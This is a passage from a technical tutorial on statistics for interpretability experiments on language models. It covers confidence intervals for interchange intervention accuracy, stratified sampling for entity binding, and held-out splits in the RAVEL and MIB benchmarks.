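Here Sᵢ is the sum of the deviations from the average over all pairs that contain input i, as either base or source. Tᵢⱼ is the sum of the deviations for the pair (i, j) and its mirror (j, i). The second term corrects for double counting, because a pair and its mirror share both inputs and so contribute twice to the first term.

In an earlier MQNLI example, swaps often failed when both the base and the source contained a negation. The true standard error for a full grid of 1,000 inputs was 0.0126. Resampling bases and sources separately would give about 0.0089, because it doesn't account for a sample with too many negations being harder in both roles. The dyadic formula does account for this. On a full grid, it gives almost the same answer as adding each input's success rates in the two roles, and it also works when the researcher has tested only some of the pairs.

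Resampling each pair with its mirror is not enough for such data. Aronow and colleagues ran simulations with 20 to 150 units in which every possible pair occurred. Standard errors that allowed only for repeated observations of the same pair were far too small, while dyadic standard errors were reliable from about 50 to 100 units upwards. Resampling each pair with its mirror is the right choice when each sentence occurs in only one pair and its mirror.

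### Few clusters and perfect scores

With few clusters, the bootstrap becomes unreliable because it treats the observed spread between clusters as the true spread, which a small sample tends to understate. If the clusters are equal in size and their averages are roughly normal, the bootstrap interval is about 9% narrower than a Student's t interval with 20 clusters, 18% narrower with 10, and 37% narrower with 5. With three clusters, the lower limit is just the lowest cluster's result, because that cluster is drawn all three times in one repetition in 27, which is more than 2.5% of repetitions. For this reason, Tanyel and Ayvaz give no interval across tasks when they describe the results for each of four large models, which come from only three tasks.

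Tanyel and Ayvaz also reran a published sentiment experiment with 22 to 28 test prompts per model. One model scored 198.8%, where 100% is the effect of swapping the whole state, and its confidence interval included 100% only because of the small-sample correction.

For averages over several categories, Zhang and colleagues publish an interval only if at least 99% of the bootstrap draws include every category, because a category that occurs in only a few blocks will be missing from some draws. Under this rule, they give no interval for one comparison with 24 swaps. They also repeat the main calculation with each block left out in turn. The estimate of 0.72 stays between 0.60 and 0.78, so no single block is responsible for it.

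If every swap succeeds, every bootstrap draw is also perfect, so one needs the earlier bound for tests without a failure. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates that ruling out a failure rate of 1% at the 5% level takes 299 trials without a failure, provided that the trials are roughly independent. For mirrored pairs, it is safer to count clusters than swaps, which means 299 clusters, or 598 swaps. If all 100 swaps in 50 mirrored clusters succeed, then with 95% confidence at most 5.8% of clusters contain a failure, so IIA is at least 0.942. Treating the swaps as independent would raise this lower bound to 0.970.

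### Comparing two sites on the same pairs

A comparison of two sites on the same pairs calls for an interval on the difference between their scores. As in the earlier MQNLI comparison, difficulties that both sites share cancel in the subtraction. The variance of the difference is

V₁ + V₂ − 2C,

where V₁ and V₂ are the variances of the separate scores and C is their covariance, which a comparison of two separate intervals leaves out. To include it, one subtracts the two outcomes for each pair and computes an interval for the average difference, using the same clusters as before.

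Zhang and colleagues' results show how much this matters, although they compare two ways of scaling an intervention rather than two sites. On 304 swaps with a Llama model, the first method produced the source's answer 165 times and the second 175 times, a difference of 0.033. If the two results came from separate samples, the 95% interval for the difference would run from −0.046 to 0.112, and chance could easily explain it. But the outcomes differ on only 12 swaps, and the second method produced the source's answer in 11 of them. The paired 95% interval runs from 0.011 to 0.055.

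This calculation treats the 304 swaps as independent. A full calculation would resample the 113 noun blocks they come from, keeping the two outcomes for each swap together. Zhang and colleagues resample this way for effect sizes. The average gap from a reference intervention was 0.181 logits with one kind of scaling and 0.021 with the other. The difference is 0.160, with an interval from 0.131 to 0.191.

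Separate intervals can also suggest a difference that the data don't support. Tanyel and Ayvaz compared a learned direction with a swap of the whole state at thousands of sites. At 4,452 of them, the interval for the learned direction lay above zero and the interval for the whole state did not. The paired difference was not significant at 152 of these sites, so the separate intervals don't establish that the learned direction had the larger effect at every one.

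## Sampling within groups of inputs when failures are concentrated: entity binding, 2026

An accuracy of 0.46 could mean that swaps fail about half the time whatever the inputs are, or that they nearly always succeed on some recognisable groups of inputs and usually fail on others. In the second case, sampling within each group gives a more precise estimate from the same number of swaps, and lets a researcher work out the accuracy for a different mix of inputs. In May 2026, Li and colleagues published a method for finding such groups from the swap results.

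### Where the positional account of entity binding works

The main example is entity binding, or keeping track of which things in a text belong together. A prompt lists ten groups of words, such as "John fills a cup with beer" and "Mary fills a jar with tea", and ends with a question such as "Who filled the jar?" According to the positional account, the model finds the jar in the second group, stores that position, and looks up the person there. Suppose the question is about the fifth group in the base input and the second group in the source input. If a swap transfers the stored position, the model should name the person in the second group of the base input.

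*Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, 2025) had already tested this account on nine language models. One test gave Gemma-2-2B-Instruct lists of 20 groups. Position alone determined the answer after a swap when the source question was about a group at the beginning or end of the list, but it explained only about 20% of answers for groups in the middle. The stored position is imprecise there, so the model often answers with someone from a nearby group. It also uses the word in the question or a direct pointer to the answer.

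Li and colleagues used the same model and looked for this pattern without giving the search any information about positions. Their method has four steps:

1. Keep only the inputs that the model answers correctly, here more than 98% of them.
2. Choose a site and run swaps between all pairs of a sample, here 512 prompts. Join two inputs with an edge if both directions succeed, as in the MoNLI study.
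3. Search for a subset in which at least 98% of the possible edges are present, a relaxed version of a clique. Remove it and search again if necessary.
4. Train a classifier to predict from an input's features which subset it belongs to.

The search in step 3 runs separately from each of the ten inputs with the most edges. Each run repeatedly adds the input that keeps the density highest and stops when every possible addition would take the density below 98%. The largest subset from the ten runs is kept. One missing edge among ten inputs already lowers the density to 97.8%, so the first ten inputs must form a true clique. Larger subsets can lack some edges. For example, a subset of 100 inputs can lack 99 of its 4,950 possible edges.

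Only 24% of all possible edges were present for entity binding. The dense subset consisted mainly of prompts that asked about groups 0, 1, 2 and 9, which are the first three and the last of ten groups numbered from zero. Below, "outer groups" means these four and "middle groups" means the other six.

Dense subsets can also show what a proposed algorithm leaves out. In a simpler test, Li and colleagues trained GPT-2 small to compute "(A and B) or C", where A, B and C are comparisons between symbols. A site that supposedly held the final answer had an accuracy of about 0.78. The search split the inputs by whether "A and B" was true, and accuracy was high within each subset and low between them. A site that holds only C would produce this pattern. If A, B and C are independent and each true half the time, such a site would score 0.81, because a swap fails only when C is false in the source and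 the two inputs differ in "A and B".

### Edge density is not accuracy

An edge requires two successful swaps, while IIA counts each swap separately. Let d be the share of input pairs for which both directions succeed, and e the share for which exactly one does. Then, leaving out pairs of an input with itself,

density = d and IIA = d + e/2.

A density of 24% is therefore compatible with any IIA from 0.24 to 0.62. The IIA is 0.24 if no pair succeeds in only one direction, and 0.62 if every remaining pair does. Pîslar and colleagues avoid this ambiguity by weighting each edge 0, 0.5 or 1, so that the average weight equals IIA.

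Swaps that work in only one direction are probably common in entity binding. Gur-Arieh and colleagues' results suggest that success depends mainly on which group the source asks about, since the source supplies the position. A swap from an outer-group source into a middle-group base should then usually work, and the reverse swap should usually fail. Such a pair has an accuracy of one half but adds no edge. The search will also exclude the middle-group prompt from the dense subset, even though it works well as a base. A subset of inputs doesn't distinguish bases from sources, so it cannot express the simpler rule that swaps work when the source asks about an outer group.

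### Sampling within groups

Once a researcher knows the groups, the next set of tests can use them. Suppose, with invented accuracies, that 40% of queries concern outer groups, as they would if all ten groups were equally common. If base and source are independent draws, the pairs fall into three kinds:

| Kind of pair | Share of pairs | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Both ask about outer groups | 0.4² = 0.16 | 0.95 |
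| One outer, one middle | 2 × 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.48 | 0.50 |
| Both ask about middle groups | 0.6² = 0.36 | 0.20 |

The overall accuracy is 0.16 × 0.95 + 0.48 × 0.50 + 0.36 × 0.20 = 0.464.

In stratified sampling, the researcher fixes the number of tests for each kind of pair instead of leaving it to chance. Let W be the share of a kind, p its true accuracy, and n its number of tests, each on a fresh pair. The estimate multiplies each observed accuracy by the known share and adds up the results. Its variance is

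Σ W² p(1 − p)/n,

where the sum runs over the kinds. The simplest choice is proportional allocation, which gives each kind its share of the tests. With N tests in all, n = NW and the variance becomes Σ W p(1 − p)/N. A simple random sample has a larger variance because

P(1 − P) = Σ W p(1 − p) + Σ W (p − P)²,

where P is the overall accuracy. The last term comes from differences between the kinds, and proportional allocation removes it. In the example, the equation reads 0.2487 = 0.1852 + 0.0635. Stratification thus cuts the variance by about a quarter, and 745 stratified tests are as informative as 1,000 simple random ones.

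The best allocation, which Neyman derived in 1934, makes the number of tests in each group proportional to W√(p(1 − p)). It assigns more tests to large groups and to groups whose outcomes vary most, and fewer to groups that nearly always succeed or fail.

| Allocation of 1,000 tests | Both outer | Mixed | Both middle | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple random sample | about 160 | about 480 | about 360 | 0.0158 |
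| Equal numbers | 333 | 333 | 334 | 0.0154 |
| Proportional | 160 | 480 | 360 | 0.0136 |
| Neyman | 83 | 573 | 344 | 0.0132 |

Sampling equal numbers of pairs from each group hardly improves the overall estimate, but it is sensible for reporting each group's accuracy with similar precision.

Better groups help more than a better allocation. Suppose the accuracy of 0.50 for mixed pairs combines 0.90 when the source question is about an outer group with 0.10 when it is about a middle group. If the researcher separates the two directions, proportional allocation cuts the variance by 56% instead of a quarter. In *A Framework for Efficient Model Evaluation through Stratification, Sampling, and Estimation*, Fogliato, Patil and colleagues (2024) estimated the accuracy of image classifiers and found that stratification reduced the error variance about tenfold on some datasets and not at all on others,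 depending on how well the groups separated the model's successes from its failures.

Neyman's rule requires the accuracies that the tests are meant to measure. A researcher can estimate them from a small pilot, but if the pilot contains five outer-outer pairs, all five succeed 77% of the time. The estimated spread is then zero, and the rule, applied mechanically, would assign this group no further tests. Its estimated accuracy would stay at 1.00 instead of 0.95, and the formula would attach no uncertainty to it. Fogliato and colleagues observed that Neyman allocation with poorly estimated spreads can do worse than a simple random sample. *TS-Neyman* (Morikawa, Pervin and Kim, 2026) reports errors more than ten times larger in some simulations with small pilots. Its method draws a plausible spread for every group before choosing each test, so a group with only a few tests still has a chance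 of getting more. On a set of online comments, the method's mean squared error was within about 8% of that of the ideal allocation.

In the example, Neyman's rule lowers the variance by only 5% compared with proportional allocation, so there is little reason to take the risk. Proportional allocation also gives the narrowest interval from Hoeffding's bound whatever the accuracies are, as *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) shows.

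Grouping matters even when a researcher runs every pair in a sample, as Li and colleagues did. In a random draw of 512 prompts, the share about outer groups will typically differ from 40% by about 2.2 percentage points. With the accuracies above, this alone gives the average a standard error of 0.0156, about the same as for a simple random sample of 1,000 fresh pairs, although the full grid takes 262,144 swaps. The same problem arose in the MQNLI example with too many negations. The researcher can prevent it by choosing exactly 40% of the prompts from outer groups, or correct it afterwards by weighting the three accuracies by 0.16, 0.48 and 0.36.

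### The same network under a new mix of queries

The weights don't have to match the mix in the test. Suppose that in some application 80% of queries concern outer groups, perhaps because people mostly ask about what they mentioned first or last. The three shares become 0.64, 0.32 and 0.04, and the accuracy is

0.64 × 0.95 + 0.32 × 0.50 + 0.04 × 0.20 = 0.776.

The accuracy can be anything from 0.20 to 0.95, depending on the share of outer-group queries. A reader who knows only the 0.464 figure cannot calculate any of these values, which is another reason to report accuracy separately for each kind of pair, with its number of tests.

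The calculation also gives an interval for the new mix without further swaps. With the 1,000 proportional tests, the estimate of 0.776 has a standard error of 0.0133 and a 95% interval of about 0.75 to 0.80. If the new mix is known beforehand, it is better to allocate the tests in proportion to it, which for the 80% mix would lower the standard error to 0.0108.

Reweighting assumes that accuracy within each kind of pair stays the same when the shares change. This assumption could fail if, for example, accuracy were lower for group 9 than for group 0 and most of the additional queries concerned group 9. Using finer groups fixes this but leaves fewer tests in each. Reweighting also can't estimate accuracy for inputs outside the tested groups. In a list of 20, group 9 is in the middle rather than at the end, so its results from lists of ten may not apply.

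### Scoring a subset chosen for its success

The groups in the example were given, but Li and colleagues found theirs by looking for swaps that succeed. Results inside their subset are therefore biased in the same way as those inside the MoNLI cliques. The subset's density is at least 98% by construction, and its IIA is at least as high.

Pure noise also contains subsets in which almost every pair of inputs has an edge. Suppose each pair among 512 inputs has an edge with probability 0.24, independently of the others. *Dense Subgraphs in Random Graphs* (Balister, Bollobás and colleagues, 2018) proves a formula for large graphs that, applied here, gives a size of about eight inputs for the largest subset with 98% of its edges. Almost all pairs inside that subset have an edge, but pairs of new inputs would have one only 24% of the time. Independent noise could not explain a subset of a hundred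 inputs. The density inside a large subset can still be an overestimate, because the search leaves out inputs that happened to do badly in this sample.

The size of the bias depends on how distinct the groups really are. In *Inference conditional on selection*, Neufeld, Perry and Witten (2026) simulated a similar procedure, using a regression tree to group observations with similar outcomes into regions. They computed ordinary 90% confidence intervals for the average in a selected region. These intervals contained the true average 36% of the time when the regions did not truly differ, and 91% of the time when the differences were strong.

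As with the choice of a site, the remedy is to score the group on new inputs. A list of particular prompts contains none of these, so the researcher needs a rule that assigns new prompts to the group before running any swaps on them. The classifier in step 4 supplies such a rule. (No rule is needed if the sample contains every possible input. Pîslar and colleagues studied a logic task with only 64 inputs, so the accuracy of a subset there is simply a fact about those inputs.)

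Li and colleagues trained two classifiers for entity binding. One uses only the position of the queried group and assigns groups 0, 1, 2 and 9 to the successful subset. The other uses features from a sparse autoencoder, computed from the model's internal state. They report these results for new inputs assigned to the subset:

| Classifier's information | IIA | Edge density |
|---|---|---|
| Position of the queried group | 0.90 | 0.81 |
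| Internal features | 0.98 | 0.97 |

According to the formula for IIA, about 18% of the pairs in the first row succeed in only one direction, and about 1% fail in both. The density of 0.81 is well below the 0.98 minimum used in the search. Selection may account for some of the difference, but the rule is also coarser than the original subset, since it includes every prompt about an outer group.

These results show that the subset was not just a quirk of the 512 prompts. An inert site could not explain them either, because it would match the prediction only when the base and source questions are about the same group. That happens in a quarter of pairs if the four outer groups are equally common. If all the swaps in those pairs succeed, an overall accuracy of 0.90 means 0.87 on impactful pairs.

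The comparison between the two classifiers is less conclusive. A classifier can raise the accuracy of its subset by including fewer inputs, so each score should be reported with the share of inputs that the subset covers. The number of new inputs also matters. Li and colleagues generated 1,024 prompts and set aside 20% of those the model answered correctly, which would be about 200, including about 80 on outer groups. If the score of 0.90 comes from all pairs of these 80, its standard error could be as high as 0.047, depending on how much the prompts differ.

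Li and colleagues conclude from the higher score that the model's own representations encode the difference between successful and unsuccessful inputs. The classifier shows that the internal features contain information about this difference, but not that they cause the swaps to succeed, because they could just be correlated with the cause. Testing this would require changing the features and checking whether the success of the swaps changes too.

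An inaccurate classifier can still be useful for sampling. Once it has sorted a new pool of inputs, the researcher knows each group's share of the pool exactly and can sample pairs at random within and between the groups. The stratified estimate is then correct on average, and poor sorting only reduces the gain in precision.

### Subsets of cities that share a language

Li and colleagues also applied their method to facts about cities from the RAVEL benchmark. They trained a subspace in the language model Llama-3.1-8B to hold only a city's language. Swapping the subspace's value from Madrid into Paris should make the model answer that people in Paris speak Spanish, without changing its answers about the city's country or time zone. On held-out data, the IIA was only 14.3%.

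The graph of successful swaps had a density of about 10%. One dense subset consisted mainly of English-speaking cities and another of Spanish-speaking cities. Each had an IIA of around 98%. Swaps between cities with different languages mostly failed. A classifier assigned 90% of new cities to the correct subset. Li and colleagues conclude that the subspace represents a few large language clusters rather than language in general.

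The evidence also fits a less favourable explanation, that the site is inert. An inert site's graph would have a separate clique for each language, just as it has one for each relation in MoNLI. If 25% of the cities were English-speaking and 18% Spanish-speaking, those two cliques alone would give a density of nearly 10%. The MoNLI study requires a clique to contain impactful pairs, which would exclude these cliques.

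The classifier's results fit both explanations, because it only has to recognise a city's language from the model's state, which can contain that information whether or not the trained subspace affects the answer. Accuracy on pairs of cities with different languages is more informative. Suppose the 14.3% and the 10% describe the same pairs, and the 10% are the pairs with a shared language, all of which succeed. Accuracy on the remaining pairs is then (0.143 − 0.10)/0.90, or about 5%. This would be higher than at an inert site, but far too low to support the claim that the subspace controls the language in the model's answer.

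## Held-out pairs and held-out entities: the RAVEL benchmark of city and attribute facts

Li and colleagues measured the 14.3% for a language subspace on held-out data, which was not used to train the subspace. Distributed alignment search (DAS) and similar methods need such a test because a high score on the training pairs may only reflect overfitting. A held-out pair may be a new combination of cities seen in training, or it may contain cities that never occurred there. Accuracy can differ widely between these two tests, and some problems with learned sites go undetected in both.

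### How RAVEL forms and scores pairs

*RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduced a benchmark for methods that try to change one fact in a language model's state without changing others. It covers 3,552 cities, 928 Nobel laureates, 986 verbs, 563 physical objects and 799 occupations. Each kind of entity has several attributes, which for a city are its country, continent, language, latitude, longitude and time zone.

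The base input is a prompt for one attribute of one entity, such as "Paris is in the continent of". The source input mentions another entity, such as Tokyo, either in a similar prompt or in a sentence from Wikipedia. The swap replaces a subspace of the state at the last token of the entity's name. If the subspace holds only the continent, the model should place Paris in Asia but still answer that people in Paris speak French.

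The benchmark scores these two requirements separately. *Cause* is accuracy on pairs where the base prompt is about the targeted attribute, so the answer should change to the source's. *Iso* is accuracy on pairs where the base prompt is about another attribute, so the answer should stay the same. The final score is the average of *Cause* and *Iso*.

Intervening on a site with no effect preserves every answer and transfers none, so a method can score about 50% without finding anything. The two component scores are therefore more informative than their average.

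### New pairs from familiar inputs

The simplest way to hold out data is to divide the pairs at random into a training set and a test set. This is a held-out pair split. Suppose a researcher has 1,000 inputs and trains a site on 10,000 random pairs. These are only 1% of the million possible pairs, so 99% of further random pairs will be new. But each training pair has room for two inputs, which makes 20,000 random draws from the 1,000 inputs. The chance that a given input never comes up is

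0.999²⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 2 × 10⁻⁹.

Practically every test pair will thus combine two inputs that the site was trained on, each about 20 times.

To get new inputs, the researcher has to divide the inputs before forming any pairs, which is a held-out input split. With 800 inputs for training and 200 for testing, the million pairs fall into four groups:

| Base | Source | Pairs | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seen in training | Seen in training | 640,000 | 64% |
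| New | Seen in training | 160,000 | 16% |
| Seen in training | New | 160,000 | 16% |
| New | New | 40,000 | 4% |

A random test sample from all million pairs would consist mostly of familiar inputs. Suppose accuracy is 0.95 when both inputs are familiar, 0.85 when one is new and 0.70 when both are. The sample would then give

0.64 × 0.95 + 0.32 × 0.85 + 0.04 × 0.70 = 0.908,

although the site succeeds only 70% of the time on new inputs. A claim about new inputs needs test pairs from the last row alone.

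There are many of these pairs, but they contain only 200 distinct inputs. If the base and source effects are the same as in the MQNLI example, 10,000 of these pairs would give a standard error of 0.020. A random sample of 10,000 from all pairs would include only 400 of them, which would give a standard error of 0.028. Holding out more inputs would reduce the error further but leave fewer for training.

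Pairs with one new input can help explain a poor result. If swaps fail with new sources but work with new bases, the subspace probably doesn't hold the right value for unfamiliar inputs. If they fail with new bases, the cause may be the part of the base's state that the swap leaves in place. Accuracy on either kind of pair doesn't predict accuracy when both inputs are new, so that case needs its own test.

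A test set of held-out prompts may still contain few new cities or templates. RAVEL's experiments used 800 cities and 90 templates, which can form 72,000 prompts. If a researcher puts a random 20% of these prompts in the test set, a test prompt's city will be new only if the other 89 prompts about that city are also in the test set, which practically never happens. The test set will have no new templates either. To test on new cities or new templates, the researcher has to split the cities or templates themselves rather than the prompts.

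| What is new in the test | Overfitting that it can detect | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Only the combination | A fit to particular pairs | A fit to particular inputs |
| One input | A fit to inputs in that role | A fit to the other input |
| Both prompts | A fit to particular prompts | A fit to cities or templates that recur |
| Entities or templates | A fit to those entities or templates | Effects that training produces on all inputs alike |

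### Results on new entities and new templates

RAVEL has two splits. The Entity split puts half of the entities in the training set, a quarter in a development set for choosing settings, and a quarter in the test set, with the same templates in all three, so neither entity in a test pair appears in training. The Context split divides the templates for each attribute in the same proportions and uses the same entities in all three sets.

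Huang and colleagues ran their experiments on the language model Llama2-7B, using 2,800 entities for which its accuracy without any swap was 94% to 97%, depending on the kind of entity. The city data included 15,000 test pairs for new cities and 33,000 for new templates.

Linear classifiers that read an attribute from the model's state were at least 99% accurate on all 23 attributes when the templates were new but the entities were familiar. With new cities, accuracy fell to 96% for the continent, 78% for the country, 60% for the language and 13% for the longitude. The state has 4,096 numbers, and the training set had only 400 cities. If each city had a single fixed state, a linear rule could almost always sort these 400 states into any classes, even random ones. A classifier can therefore get the right answers for familiar cities by learning which city is which.

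Swaps are less prone to this because the value comes from the source, not from the classifier's list of known answers. They still worked less often with new entities. The figures below are percentages averaged over the five kinds of entity. Huang and colleagues trained multi-task DAS both to transfer the targeted attribute and to leave the others unchanged.

| Method | New entities: Cause | Iso | Score | New templates: Cause | Iso | Score |
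|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder | 29.2 | 67.9 | 48.6 | 32.0 | 61.6 | 46.8 |
| DAS | 47.7 | 65.2 | 56.5 | 63.5 | 51.1 | 57.3 |
| Multi-task DAS | 32.5 | 87.8 | 60.1 | 48.2 | 83.0 | 65.6 |

DAS gets almost the same final score on both splits. Its rate of transferring the attribute is 16 points lower for new entities, but its higher Iso score offsets the drop. The sparse autoencoder's features score no better than a site where intervening has no effect.

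Past tenses of new verbs are an extreme case. DAS transferred the source verb's past tense in 92.0% of pairs but preserved the other attributes in only 11.9%, so it moved nearly everything about the verb. Multi-task DAS preserved the other attributes in 88.4% of pairs but transferred the past tense in only 1.2%, so it had almost no effect. The two sites have scores of 52 and 45, although they fail in opposite ways.

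Whether new entities or new templates are the harder test depends on the attribute. Multi-task DAS transferred an object's colour in 61.5% of pairs with new templates and 19.8% with new objects, but it transferred a city's language in 20.0% of pairs with new templates and 51.7% with new cities. One unusual template could have a large influence on the language result, because the 90 city templates come to about 15 per attribute, of which roughly four are in the test set.

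Neither split tests a new city in a new template. If a researcher held out a quarter of the cities and a quarter of the templates, only one prompt in 16 would have both a new city and a new template. The Entity split also doesn't hold out attribute values. A new French city will usually share its country with cities in the training set, so success on it doesn't show that the subspace would work for a country that training never included. Testing that would require holding out every city in some countries.

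### The splits and scores of MIB

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) is a wider benchmark that includes part of RAVEL. Each of its main tasks has a training set, a validation set, a public test set and a private test set kept on the organisers' server. Researchers submit a learned site and get a score back. The private set protects against the bias from picking the best of many versions on the test set, which no split of public data can prevent.

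Tasks differ in what is new in the test set. In indirect object identification (IOI), a model has to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to". No two sets share any names, objects, places or templates, so both members of a test pair are new except for the general form of the sentence. In two-digit addition, the training set has 34,400 questions and there are only 100 numbers with at most two digits, so the test set can contain new questions but hardly any new numbers.

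MIB also fixes which source inputs go with each base input, because Mueller and colleagues consider this choice a large part of the task's definition. They say that careless sampling of sources can leave out crucial settings. For addition, half of the pairs are random. The other half isolate the carried digit, for example by changing 17 + 75 to 11 + 71, so that only a swap of the carry should affect the answer.

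In the RAVEL part, half of the base prompts ask about the targeted attribute and half about another. A site with no effect would again score at least 50%, and more if the base and source cities often share a value. DAS scored 85% for continent, 67% for country and 70% for language at its best layer in Gemma-2-2B, and 83%, 64% and 70% in Llama-3.1-8B. Copying the whole state, which changes all attributes at once, scored 53% to 62%.

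These scores should be read with the same caution as RAVEL's. If a subspace scores 70% and never disturbs another attribute, it transfers the targeted attribute in only 40% of pairs. Test sets can also be small. MIB's multiple-choice task has only 50 test questions, so a score of 0.91 from one run through them would have a standard error of about 0.04.

Later entries improved on the original scores. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), which covers a competition based on MIB, reports that methods using non-linear functions during training brought substantial gains in locating variables. A higher score on held-out data does not by itself show that a method has found the network's own variable.

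### What remains after a held-out test

In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz compare learned swaps with an untrained swap that copies the whole state at the same site from the source run. They do this first at the readout, the last layer's state at the last token. The model computes its answer from this state alone, so copying all of it has the same effect as replacing the whole base input with the source input. Tanyel and Ayvaz call this the total effect, T, and measure it as the change in the log odds of the source's answer over the base's.

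Their RAVEL tasks use two values of one attribute, such as Asia and Europe, and the base and source share a template. They trained DAS to find a single direction in the readout, using the usual cross-entropy loss, which rewards a higher probability for the source's answer. In a typical case, the languages of cities in Llama-3.2-3B, swapping along this direction moved the log odds by about 2.7 times T, so a small part of the state had a much larger effect than the whole.

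To check whether the direction had overfitted its training prompts, Tanyel and Ayvaz trained it again and tested it on RAVEL's test prompts, which use other templates, but they did not hold out cities. A combination of task and model qualified if a separate search found a direction whose effect on the test pairs was significantly above T. The DAS direction's effect was significantly above T in 223 of the 224 qualifying combinations.

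Tanyel and Ayvaz use an example with two coordinates to explain how swapping part of a state can have a larger effect than swapping all of it. Suppose the source's state differs from the base's by (1, 0), and the log odds equal the sum of the two coordinates. Copying the whole state raises the log odds by 1. Swapping only along the direction 22.5° from the first axis moves the state by (0.854, 0.354) and raises the log odds by 1.207. The extra effect comes from the second coordinate, which the swap changes even though it is the same in the base and the source. Swapping the rest of the state as well would move the second coordinate back and lower the log odds by 0.207.

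If the log odds depend only on the second coordinate, copying the whole state doesn't change them, but a swap along the diagonal still raises them by 0.5. Such a direction makes a site look important even though the difference between the two inputs has no effect through that site.

Held-out data can't reveal this because the same geometry applies to new inputs. One can write a direction's effect on a given city as

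effect = shared part + part specific to that city,

where the second part averages to zero over all cities. Training can fit the specific parts of the cities it uses, and a test on new cities removes that advantage on average. The shared part remains, and it includes any excess that the direction produces on every city alike.

The excess comes largely from the training objective. Cross-entropy keeps rewarding a larger effect until the source's answer is nearly certain. When Tanyel and Ayvaz started from the same directions but used a loss that targeted T, the effect differed from T by a median of 3.7% on the RAVEL tasks. With cross-entropy, the median effect was 2.35 times T.

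At sites inside the network, copying the whole state usually has less effect than T, so they measured that effect at each site. The learned direction had a significantly larger effect than copying the whole state at 16,489 of 18,221 sites in six small models. At 4,300 sites, the learned direction had an effect even though copying the whole state had no significant positive effect, either alone or in combination with another part of the sentence. Most of these effects were small, with a median of 0.04 times T.

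The excess also affects accuracy. At the readout, copying the whole state succeeds exactly when the network answers the source input correctly. The median accuracy of this copying was 93% to 97%, depending on the model, while learned directions reached 96% to 100%. DAS exceeded T in 1,103 combinations, on RAVEL and other tasks. Its accuracy was significantly higher than the network's own in 555 of these and lower in 13. In another 317, both accuracies were perfect, so the excess could not have shown up in IIA.

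None of this proves that a learned site is wrong. Some researchers regard effects that the whole state doesn't produce as illusions, while others regard them as evidence of causal structure that the network has but seldom uses. Tanyel and Ayvaz leave that question open, but their results mean that a higher score alone is not better evidence that the network uses the site. A sensible precaution is to report the accuracy of copying the whole state on the same held-out pairs. This works only for pairs where the targeted attribute should change, because copying the whole state is bound to fail when another attribute has to stay the same.

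### Alignments that learn the task

Sutter and colleagues raise a more general objection in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*. DAS uses a rotation, which is a linear map, but the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require linearity. They prove that if the map need not be linear, any network can be matched to any algorithm, under assumptions they consider reasonable. In one of their experiments, non-linear maps reached an IIA of 100% on the IOI task in language models that had random weights and could not do the task.

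Hierarchical equality illustrates how this can happen. If an early layer only records which four objects the network has seen, a flexible map could compare the right-hand objects itself, store "equal" or "unequal" in a coordinate, exchange that coordinate between base and source, and translate the result back into a state with suitable objects. The later layers would then give the predicted answer, even though the map did the comparing and the early layer did not. Testing on held-out objects detects memorising, so it may miss this problem if the map has learned the general rule for equality.

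Allowing only linear maps excludes the most extreme cases, but Sutter and colleagues observed that even a linear map can score higher than the network itself and suggest that it "may also 'learn the task'". Tanyel and Ayvaz's results support this concern, since a single linear direction exceeded the whole state. They also cite an earlier benchmark, CausalGym, which found that DAS has an effect even in a newly initialised network.

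Allowing only linear maps can also exclude genuine variables. Csordás and colleagues' smallest recurrent networks appeared to encode a symbol's position in the magnitude of its representation, and a linear subspace could not separate the positions. Mueller and colleagues found only weak evidence that models doing addition represent the carried digit, with a best score of 65% in Llama-3.1-8B. They suggest that the models may either lack this variable or represent it non-linearly. But if non-linear maps are allowed, Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how much complexity a gain in accuracy justifies, which is the dilemma in their paper's title.

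Tanyel and Ayvaz propose a different requirement, that the network itself produce the effect at the site. Copying the whole state can check this for any form of map, although their mathematical account of the excess covers only linear subspaces. A useful second check is to train the same kind of map on a network with random weights. If that map scores nearly as well on held-out inputs, the score on the trained network is weak evidence of what the network learned in training. Both checks would help to interpret the gains from non-linear methods on MIB.

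### Test sample, training sample and random seed

A score on held-out pairs is uncertain for three reasons. Different test inputs would have given a different score. Different training inputs would have led to a different site. A different random seed might also have led to a different site, even with the same data, because training starts from a random direction and takes the pairs in random order.

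RAVEL's 15,000 test pairs for cities come from 200 cities. If the pairs were independent, the standard error would be at most 0.004. Because cities are reused, it could be as high as 0.05, by the earlier rule that a large grid of n inputs gives at least as precise an estimate as n/2 independent pairs. The published scores come from a single training run, so they can't be used to estimate the other two sources. The choice of layer may also have added some bias, since the main text describes each score as the highest across layers on the test set, although an appendix gives fixed layers and settings chosen on the development set.

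Tanyel and Ayvaz trained each readout direction from three random starts. The resulting directions were usually close, with a median cosine of 0.979 after one pass through the data and 0.995 after ten, where 1 means the same direction. But in one sentiment task with the small model Pythia-160m, the three effects after one pass were 1.47, 1.38 and 0.15 times T. Their average is 1.00, and a 95% interval from these three values would run from −0.83 to 2.83. An interval computed by resampling only the test pairs would not reflect how much a fourth direction might differ from these three.

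Which sources matter depends on the claim. If it concerns one particular learned site, the training data and seed are part of what defines that site, and only the test sample adds uncertainty. If the claim is that DAS finds sites with a certain accuracy in this network, all three count. When they act independently, their variances add:

variance = test variance + training variance + seed variance.

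Suppose the standard deviations are 0.02 for the test sample, 0.04 for the training sample and 0.03 for the seed. The table compares ways of spending more effort on the broader claim:

| Design | Standard error |
|---|---|
| One run | 0.054 |
| One run, four times as many test inputs | 0.051 |
| Five seeds with the same training inputs | 0.047 |
| Five new training samples, each with its own seed | 0.030 |

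Running five seeds helps only a little here because every run uses the same training inputs. Drawing new training samples helps much more, but suitable inputs may be scarce. A common substitute is to divide the inputs into five parts and train five times, leaving out a different part for testing each time. Any two of these training sets share three quarters of their inputs, so the five scores tend to differ less than scores from separate samples would. Treating them as independent would make the interval too narrow.

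## Held-out input distributions: from Alpaca's price comparisons to predicting errors on new inputs

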